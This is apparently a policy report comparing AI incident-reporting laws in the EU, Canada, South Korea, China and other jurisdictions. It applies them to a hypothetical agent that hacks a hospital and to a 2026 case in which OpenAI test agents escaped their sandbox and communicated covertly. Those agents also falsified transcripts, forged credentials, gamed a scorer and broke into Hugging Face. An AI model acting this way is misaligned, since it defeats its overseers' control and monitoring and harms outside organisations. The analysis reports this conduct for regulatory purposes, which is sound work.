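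The Code of Practice, the voluntary route to compliance that also governs the threat filings described earlier, supplies the numbers. Its deadlines for an initial report are close to those for high-risk systems, with an extra one for cybersecurity:

| What the incident led to | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
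| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely causal connection is enough. They allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the European Commission's text of the Code does not define.

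Suppose the hospital is in Lyon, and Larkfield has signed the Code and already sells its model in the EU. On 12 March, Larkfield establishes that its agent broke into the hospital's system and changed the medication schedule. The break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due on 17 March. If the patient's serious illness were the only listed result, Larkfield would have until 27 March.

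The initial report must cover, to the best of the company's knowledge, when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, which model was involved and the evidence of its role. Larkfield must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. This is far more information than California's four-item form requires.

If the incident remains unresolved, Larkfield must file an interim report at least every four weeks, so the first would be due by 14 April. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if Larkfield resolved the incident on 30 April, it would have until 29 June. It must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It must also cover any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses.

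The developer has some control over when its final report is due, because an incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A slow developer can therefore postpone its final report for months, though it must keep filing interim ones.

The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by helping users and other companies report problems. They must keep their records for at least five years. One of the Code's recitals explains that companies should track information continuously because evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

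The EU rules do not require an outside investigation to check the company's account of the cause, which GovAI criticises in its September brief. The AI Office can ask questions and evaluate the model, but its understanding of the incident starts with what the developer chose to examine.

The recital also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission repeated this when it published its reporting template in November 2025, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This assurance is weaker than a safe harbour because it doesn't stop the Commission from using the facts in a report to start an investigation.

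**Companies outside the Code.** A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay. Unless it follows a recognised European standard, *Article 55* also requires it to show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code's deadlines don't bind it. If it took 12 days to report a cyberattack by its model, it could argue that it needed the time to find out what had happened. The Commission would probably still compare the delay with the Code's five-day deadline, since no other official figure exists, but would have to show that the delay was undue.

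### What applies now

The duty for systemic-risk models has applied since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* notes. Developers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a European Commission FAQ. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers, including for refusing to take corrective measures or giving incomplete information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

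The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legislators explained in its recitals that technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule, which had made compliance harder than expected.

But the Omnibus doesn't list Article 73 among the rules it delays. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out the amended timetable, in which only the first three sections of Chapter III start late. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the timetable alone suggests that providers have had to report incidents since 2 August 2026.

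However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool on sale today falls under that exemption, so its provider almost certainly has nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

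Article 111 will continue to exempt some older systems after the delay ends. If the recruitment firm launches its tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never have to report an incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. For private employers and banks, the exemption gives providers an incentive not to redesign old systems, which the Act's safety requirements never covered either.

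### Can a serious incident escape the rules?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face but may not require reports of future incidents. The text of the Act and the Code mostly supports their argument.

The Act defines an incident by the harm it causes. If Larkfield's agent escaped from its test environment, entered a company's server, read a few unimportant files and left, it might have caused none of the four harms. A near miss like this doesn't trigger an incident report on its own. Under the Code, a near miss matters only as background to an incident the company already has to report, or as a reason to update its model report. The Next Web similarly criticizes the lack of an obvious deadline when a model does something unintended that has no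 concrete result.

The Code's five-day deadline fills part of this gap, because the Code lists cyberattacks and theft of weights as serious breaches. But it is unclear whether the Code can widen the duty. Its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that a cybersecurity breach must also cause one of the four harms, and that the Code only shortens the deadline from 15 days to five. The AI Office could answer that the Code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That seems the better reading for a company that chose to sign. A company that didn't sign could rely on the Act alone, and would then have to report stolen weights only if the theft counted as serious harm to property or led to another listed harm.

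Article 3 refers to an incident involving an "AI system", while Article 55 regulates models, which are legally only components of systems. This mismatch probably matters little for agents, because the European Commission says in its list of questions that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be an AI system.

**Unreleased models.** A larger gap concerns models that a developer has not yet put on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets this as putting such models outside the Act altogether. Unreleased models can still cause incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released.

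There are good arguments against such a broad exclusion. The Act requires developers to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model during development, which would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to the model until release. Signatories to the Code promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code generally treats different versions of a model as one model. If Larkfield's agent ran on an experimental version of a model that the company already sold in Europe, Larkfield would have a weak case for not reporting the incident.

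A model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from the exception for purely internal processes. But under Article 3, a company's internal use of a system counts as putting it into service only if it is "own use in the Union". The rule would therefore probably cover the model if Larkfield's engineers in Dublin used it every day, but probably not if only its staff in California did.

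The hardest case is therefore an entirely new model that Larkfield has tested only in California and that breaks into the hospital in Lyon. The patient's illness could satisfy the definition of a serious incident, but Larkfield could argue that no general-purpose model, as the Act defines the term, was involved. If it had signed the Code, the AI Office could point to its promise to report. Larkfield could reply that the Code is a way of complying with Article 55 and can't create a duty where that article doesn't apply. (A separate exemption, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It is unlikely to help a company that intends to sell the model.)

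The Commission may soon have to take a position. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the case raises this question about models that escape from testing. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI had notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but that doesn't establish that the law required it to.

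## What have other countries enacted or abandoned?

Canada proposed a duty to report harm from AI in 2022, three years before California enacted one, but abandoned the proposal in 2025. South Korea's law is in force, but the government has promised not to impose fines under it for at least a year. China requires some companies to report incidents within an hour, but its shortest deadlines apply to network damage, whether or not AI caused it.

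| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI bill, original text (2022) | Actual or likely material harm from a high-impact system | "As soon as feasible" | Minister | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Canada's AI bill, proposed amendments (2023) | Serious harm, or safeguards that fail to reduce the risk of it | For regulations to set | AI and Data Commissioner | Lapsed January 2025 |
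| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Serious incident involving a high-performance model | Seven days, in a draft notice | Science ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use | "Promptly" for content | Relevant authorities | In force since August 2023 |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Large incident that harms networks, systems or data | Four hours; one hour for critical infrastructure | Relevant authorities | In force since November 2025 |
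| Vietnam's AI law | Serious incident | For the government to set | State authorities | In force since March 2026 |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Serious security incident | For the regulator to set | Regulator | Passed the Senate in December 2024 |

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which otherwise dealt mainly with privacy. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out AIDA's original wording alongside later changes. Under AIDA, a company responsible for an AI system had to assess whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, the company had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system.

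Section 12 of the bill would have required a company to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if use of its "high-impact" system resulted in material harm or was likely to. This trigger was wider than California's in one way, because it covered likely harm as well as harm that had already happened. But the bill left the criteria for "high-impact" to future regulations, so no company could tell from the text whether the duty would apply to it.

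The bill also defined harm as something that happens to an individual, such as injury, psychological harm, damage to property or economic loss. If Larkfield's agent had wiped a hospital's billing records, the hospital's own loss wouldn't have counted, however large.

In November 2023 Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments that made the country's AI bill much more detailed (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). They listed seven classes of high-impact use: hiring, access to services, biometrics, moderating or ranking online content, health care and emergencies, courts, and policing. They also added duties for general-purpose systems and made whoever managed a system's operations responsible for reporting.

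Suppose a telehealth company that serves several provinces uses an AI tool to rank incoming patients. A nurse notices that the tool has put a man with a probable heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and calls an ambulance in time. Under the original text, the company would have had to decide whether the tool was likely to cause material harm. Under the amendments, it would have had to investigate if it reasonably suspected that the tool's safeguards didn't work. If they didn't, it would have had to stop using the tool until it had fixed the problem, report to a new AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner again when it resumed using the tool.

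According to the department's guide, this covered near misses, in which luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm. The clause itself was broader. It depended only on whether the safeguards were effective, so a failed test could have been enough without a near miss. This is close to Ortega's proposal to require developers to report any event that weakens their safety claims.

The amended duty had two weaknesses. It dropped the words "as soon as feasible" without replacing them, so the deadline would have depended on regulations. It also made a shutdown automatic whenever a report was due, which would have given a company that depended on its tool a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards were good enough. A better clause would have required the report first and a shutdown only when the danger justified one.

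AIDA would have produced few threat filings. Before releasing a general-purpose system, a developer would have had to assess its foreseeable adverse impacts, test its safeguards and have a qualified third party assess its compliance, but the developer would have kept the records rather than filing them. The Commissioner could have ordered the developer to hand over its "accountability framework", a description of its risk policies, and could have audited the developer on reasonable suspicion of a violation. The guide says that companies wouldn't have had to demonstrate compliance during research and development, so an accident like Larkfield's, which began with in-house testing, might have fallen outside the bill.

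Bill C-27 moved slowly before it died, as Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* shows. The government introduced it on 16 June 2022, but the committee didn't start its study until 26 September 2023. Champagne promised amendments that day, but the text of the AI amendments arrived nine weeks later, when the committee was already hearing witnesses. The committee heard 69 witnesses over 31 meetings. It began clause-by-clause review in April 2024 and had considered only 11 amendments when it paused at the end of May.

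One dispute was over a data protection tribunal proposed in the privacy part of the bill, and others were over AIDA itself. A committee member described hearing "a great deal of unease" about AIDA's lack of detail and the criminal liability it imposed, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Champagne's department also acknowledged a complaint that the same ministry would both promote and police the AI industry. The amendments only partly addressed this complaint, by moving investigations to a Commissioner who would still have worked inside the ministry.

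Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and all pending bills, as Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* explains. Champagne had warned the committee that failing to act would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years".

### What Canada is doing instead

The Canadian government has not revived AIDA. Its June 2026 national AI strategy doesn't announce a general AI statute, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* expected the industry to welcome that. The Government of Canada (2026) calls a new privacy bill, C-36, a cornerstone of the strategy, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no equivalent of AIDA in the bill.

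Another bill, C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, comes closest to a duty to report incidents. It would require AI chatbot services to disclose their criteria and procedures for telling the police about users who might hurt others. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes this as a direct response to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to alert the police about users who had planned scenarios involving gun violence, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure.

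The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that chatbots would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt somebody and direct the user to human support. A new commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The summary gives no deadline for doing so.

C-34's duty to notify the police concerns dangerous users, so it would not require a developer to tell anyone if a model deceived the developer or hacked a hospital. Like AIDA, the bill also leaves key decisions for later. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 of them, 19 left to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that doesn't exist yet. The bill was still in committee on 1 December.

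### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Like the EU, South Korea regulates sensitive uses and powerful models separately. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules.

CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* defines "high-impact AI", the category for sensitive uses, as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in one of ten listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans and student assessment. The government can add others by decree. Canada's seven classes included courts and social media feeds, but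 not power plants or water supplies.

South Korea requires companies that supply high-impact AI to plan how to protect users, provide for human oversight and document what they have done, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put the AI into a product. None of these duties requires them to report an accident. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, its supplier may have to report this to the health regulator under medical device law, but the system's high-impact status under the AI act doesn't create another duty to report.

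The incident duty applies to the other category, "high-performance" AI. Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science minister, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes. The submission is therefore a threat filing that also covers incident preparation. Unlike California's framework, it goes to a government department.

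South Korea's act has the same compute threshold as California's, 10^26 operations. But Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that under the draft decree a model also had to meet criteria set by the minister. A model could therefore be large enough for California's act and still not be covered by South Korea's.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four levels of rules: the act, the decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The reporting deadline, seven days after a serious incident, was set in a draft safety notice, on the third level. If Larkfield's accident had happened in Busan and the seven days ran from 12 March, when the company established that its agent was responsible, its report would have been due on 19 March. The ministry can amend a notice without going back to the National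 Assembly, so it can easily improve or relax the deadline.

**Fines.** The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, or about 0.001% of Larkfield's annual revenue. Under the act as passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT can't fine a developer directly for violating Article 32. It must first order the developer to correct the violation, and can fine it only for disobeying. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so none is likely before late January 2027. The fine gives a large developer almost no reason to comply, but it will probably do so anyway to stay on good terms with the government of a country where it wants to do business.

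Reactions to the draft decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act ranged from "effectively unregulated" to "detrimental to competitiveness", according to a headline in Lee (2025), *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the industry-friendly American think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers oversight of how AI performs to "process-heavy reporting". That complaint is reasonable for risk plans but applies less well to incident reports, which are among the few regulatory documents that describe how a system actually performed.

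*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), published in the Korea Herald on the day the law took effect, describes South Korea as the first country to establish formal safety requirements for frontier AI. South Korea may be the first single country to do so, but the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025.

### China: filings about content, deadlines for networks

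China has regulated generative AI since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. A company whose publicly available service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment. It must also file details of its algorithm, along with a self-assessment, with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

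These are threat filings, but they mostly concern what a model might say. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, many of them categories of forbidden or discriminatory content. For one of its tests, a company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers are acceptable. A model could do well on such a test and still be able to break out of its test environment.

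Under the same measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. These duties cover failures of the model itself only when the failure is an illegal output. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a model's escape during in-house testing wouldn't trigger a report.

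China's short deadlines come from separate cybersecurity measures, in force since 1 November 2025. Network operators have four hours to report an incident and critical infrastructure operators have one, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. The measures don't specify when these periods begin, but the firm thinks they probably begin when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

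Network operators in China, whether domestic or foreign, have to report only fairly large incidents. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information.

These deadlines apply to an AI failure only if it harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, according to the definition in DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025). The cause can be an attack, human error or a software defect. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers could therefore cause a reportable incident without any attack, but a chatbot that recommended a fatal dose while running normally would not.

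The duty would also probably fall on the hospital, as the operator of the damaged network, not on the company that built the agent. So if Larkfield's agent had entered a large hospital's network in Shanghai and disabled it, officials might have heard within hours that the hospital was in trouble, but not that an AI agent was responsible, because the hospital might not have known. California's slow report from the developer would be more useful for learning how models fail than a four-hour report from the victim.

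### Vietnam, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. Involving deployers is sensible because they often see the harm first. The law leaves the detailed procedure to the government. Most systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, but those in health care, education and finance have until September 2027.

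Brazil's Bill 2338 would require companies to report serious security incidents, using criteria similar to the EU's. These include incidents that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure, badly damage property or the environment, or seriously violate fundamental rights. Companies would have to report within a reasonable time, which a regulator would define. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

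Japan chose not to require companies to report AI incidents. Under its AI promotion act of 2025, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy and can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, but it cannot fine them. Officials can therefore ask a company about an incident, but they may have to learn of it from someone other than the company.

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators and voluntary testing. Its closest reporting duty is in the NIS Regulations, which cover the security of network and information systems. According to *Report a NIS incident*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), certain digital service providers must report an incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it if it has a "substantial impact" on their service. To judge the impact, they consider how many users were affected, how long the incident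 lasted and how far the disruption spread. A cloud company whose AI agent crashed its own service might have to report. The rule would probably not apply if the agent quietly broke into somebody else's system while the company's service kept running.

### Why South Korea's law passed and Canada's didn't

The South Korean and Canadian legislatures both left important details for later, and South Korea's act delegated even the compute threshold, so vagueness alone can't explain the difference. Canadian critics objected to vagueness combined with criminal liability, which is more serious because a company could have faced prosecution under rules that nobody had yet written.

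Political agreement probably mattered more. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* recounts that legislators merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024 with support from both main parties. They did so in the same month that the president declared martial law and the assembly impeached him. Canada was also in a political crisis, and its bill lapsed when Parliament closed 11 days later, with the committee still divided and most of its work on the bill undone.

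South Korea's act also gave companies benefits they wanted. The article titles in the official translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) include help for small firms, AI clusters and data centres, and only a handful of articles impose safety duties. Champagne could offer Canadian companies little beyond public trust and legal certainty, and the unfinished definitions undermined that certainty. Two countries are too few to establish a general pattern, and South Korea's small fines may have won as much support as the subsidies did.

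Regulators can impose reporting deadlines more easily when they can attach them to an existing law. China's cybersecurity measures created no new substantive obligations, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), so the regulator didn't have to win an argument about AI first. But such a rule keeps its original subject, which here is the health of networks. Canada's latest bill is also limited, because legislators wrote its police notification provisions after a shooting, and those provisions address the kind of failure that people were angry about. AIDA's near-miss clause might have helped the government learn about other kinds of failure, but no comparable disaster had prompted it.

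## Did the reporting laws catch the AI incidents of 2026?

Mostly they didn't. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's reporting law had been in force for six months and the EU's for nearly a year. OpenAI notified the EU, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. California officials concluded that their law didn't apply.

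### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. Both ran with some safeguards switched off so the test would show their full abilities. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI later published.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
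| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices such access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the hacking test; they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
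| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 10 August | California officials discuss the incident at a legislative hearing |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |

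Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

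Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated the attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

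The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove any non-public information from their post. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the signs in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope.

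Those omissions are serious because a reporting deadline usually starts when the company learns something, and no one has published an independent account of what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. OpenAI's own account, which may well be true, is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

The early public statements also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the second model as "pre-release" and wrote that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues then found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A report filed within 72 hours would probably have contained both mistakes,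 and California's act makes corrections optional.

### Did the incident meet California's threshold?

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was clearly right about most of the act's definition. A loss of control or a theft of weights qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and the hack caused neither. Nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe.

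The clause on deceptive models is harder to rule out because it doesn't require harm. But it applies only if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The incidents certainly involved some deception. Wijk and colleagues found falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Whenever agents explained why, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. A false transcript also misleads anyone who later uses it to monitor the agent, whatever the agent's motive. This holds even if, as OpenAI could argue, a scorer only marks a test and is neither a control nor a monitor. Agents also used forged credentials on OpenAI's internal systems, which is more plainly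 deception to get around a control.

California's act excludes deception during a test only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception does not cover it, although KQED reports that the act "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. If the exception covered every test, a developer could ignore all deception during testing, and that condition would have no effect.

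Another case in KQED's article shows what the exception is for. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed system and make contact. If the model had deceived its developer to do so, the test would have been designed to elicit that behaviour. But Mythos went beyond the challenge and worked out a route to the wider internet, which the exception would not fit well.

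OpenAI had isolated the agents so that they would attack only the targets in the test. The company might still argue that prompting the models to use complex methods of attack invited them to get around whatever was in their way, but that argument seems weak.

The requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk is a much better defence. In favour of reporting, the act's list of catastrophic events includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Against reporting, the agents were trying to pass a test, the falsified transcripts were minor, and breaking into a software platform falls far short of killing 50 people. The clause also ties the increased risk to the deception, but this incident was alarming mostly because of the hacking.

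So the state's conclusion is defensible, but only because of the catastrophic-risk requirement. The existence of an evaluation shouldn't have settled the matter. Snow testified 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence about falsified transcripts, and that evidence was a good reason for the office to look again.

If the clause applied, OpenAI's report was due on 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. By then the company had published more than California's four-item form requires.

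A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that legislators never meant the act to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That describes the act fairly, and the limit is sensible, since an office that deals with catastrophic AI risk doesn't need to hear about a criminal stealing an AI company's payroll data. But this reply doesn't answer the criticism very well, because in this case the AI was the attacker and its developer had lost control of it. A law could cover incidents like this without covering every hack.

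Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing and has since introduced AB 1, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

New York's RAISE Act would probably have produced the same result had it been in force, because it defines a critical safety incident in the same words. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had grounds for a reasonable belief that it had occurred on 20 July and would have had until 23 July to report it. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so the state would not have learned of it any sooner under the shorter deadline. New York would also have had to show that the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. That would be easy for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but perhaps not for a research model that only a few OpenAI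 staff used.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several possible triggers. At least two seem to fit, assuming the models were above the bill's size and cost thresholds. OpenAI's controls failed badly, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without any user asking them to.

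The bill also required the event to have demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm". An opponent could say the break-in revealed a danger without increasing it. Wiener could answer that hundreds of agents spent days outside their developer's control with working credentials for another company's systems, which made serious harm more likely while it lasted. His claim is plausible, and the incident fits SB 1047 better than SB 53, but the attorney general might still have had to argue in court that the risk had increased.

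Even if Wiener is right, the state would have learned little from the report on the Hugging Face attack, because under the 72-hour deadline it would not have been due until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A report about the earlier trouble would have been more useful. If OpenAI's discovery on 5 July had counted as a failure of its controls, its report would have been due on 8 July, the day agents reached the internet again. The attorney general's staff probably could not have read such a report and intervened within three days, and OpenAI's own engineers restarted the tests despite knowing the same facts.

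Wiener's stronger argument concerns the parts of SB 1047 that weren't about reporting. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start work on mandatory audits and on requiring companies to prevent such losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nobody can check these claims, and a yearly audit might not have examined the right test environment or might not have happened by July.

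Wiener was running for Congress when he made his claim, and he had told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret it. Khanna still prefers federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

A better counterfactual is the July 2025 draft of SB 53, before legislators narrowed its trigger. Under that draft, a loss of control that caused financial loss was enough to require a report. Hugging Face almost certainly had to spend money on investigation and repairs, so the draft would probably have applied. California could have covered this incident without the audits or shutdown powers that made SB 1047 controversial.

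### Did EU law require a report?

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about incidents before they became public, according to the online article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is accurate, OpenAI made contact by 21 July. The Code of Practice allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 25 July. An early phone call or email isn't necessarily a formal report, though.

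Whether OpenAI had to report depends partly on what harm the agents did. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, since the attack caused none of the four listed harms. They note that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable. OpenAI had signed the Code, which lists such breaches, and a company that promised to follow the Code can't easily rely on the narrower text of the Act instead.

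Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act doesn't make clear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI never planned to test anything on Hugging Face, so "real-world testing" doesn't describe the attack well. Still, it would be odd if the Act covered a planned trial on a real company but not an accidental attack on one.

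OpenAI may not be able to use the exemption anyway. DIGITAL SME, a European trade association, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released and was available in Europe. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the attack to the research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. The version being tested had fewer safeguards than the one customers used, but the Code generally treats versions of a model as the same model.

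The EU reporting duty therefore probably applied because of the model that played the smaller part in the attack. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, it would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting an almost identical attack.

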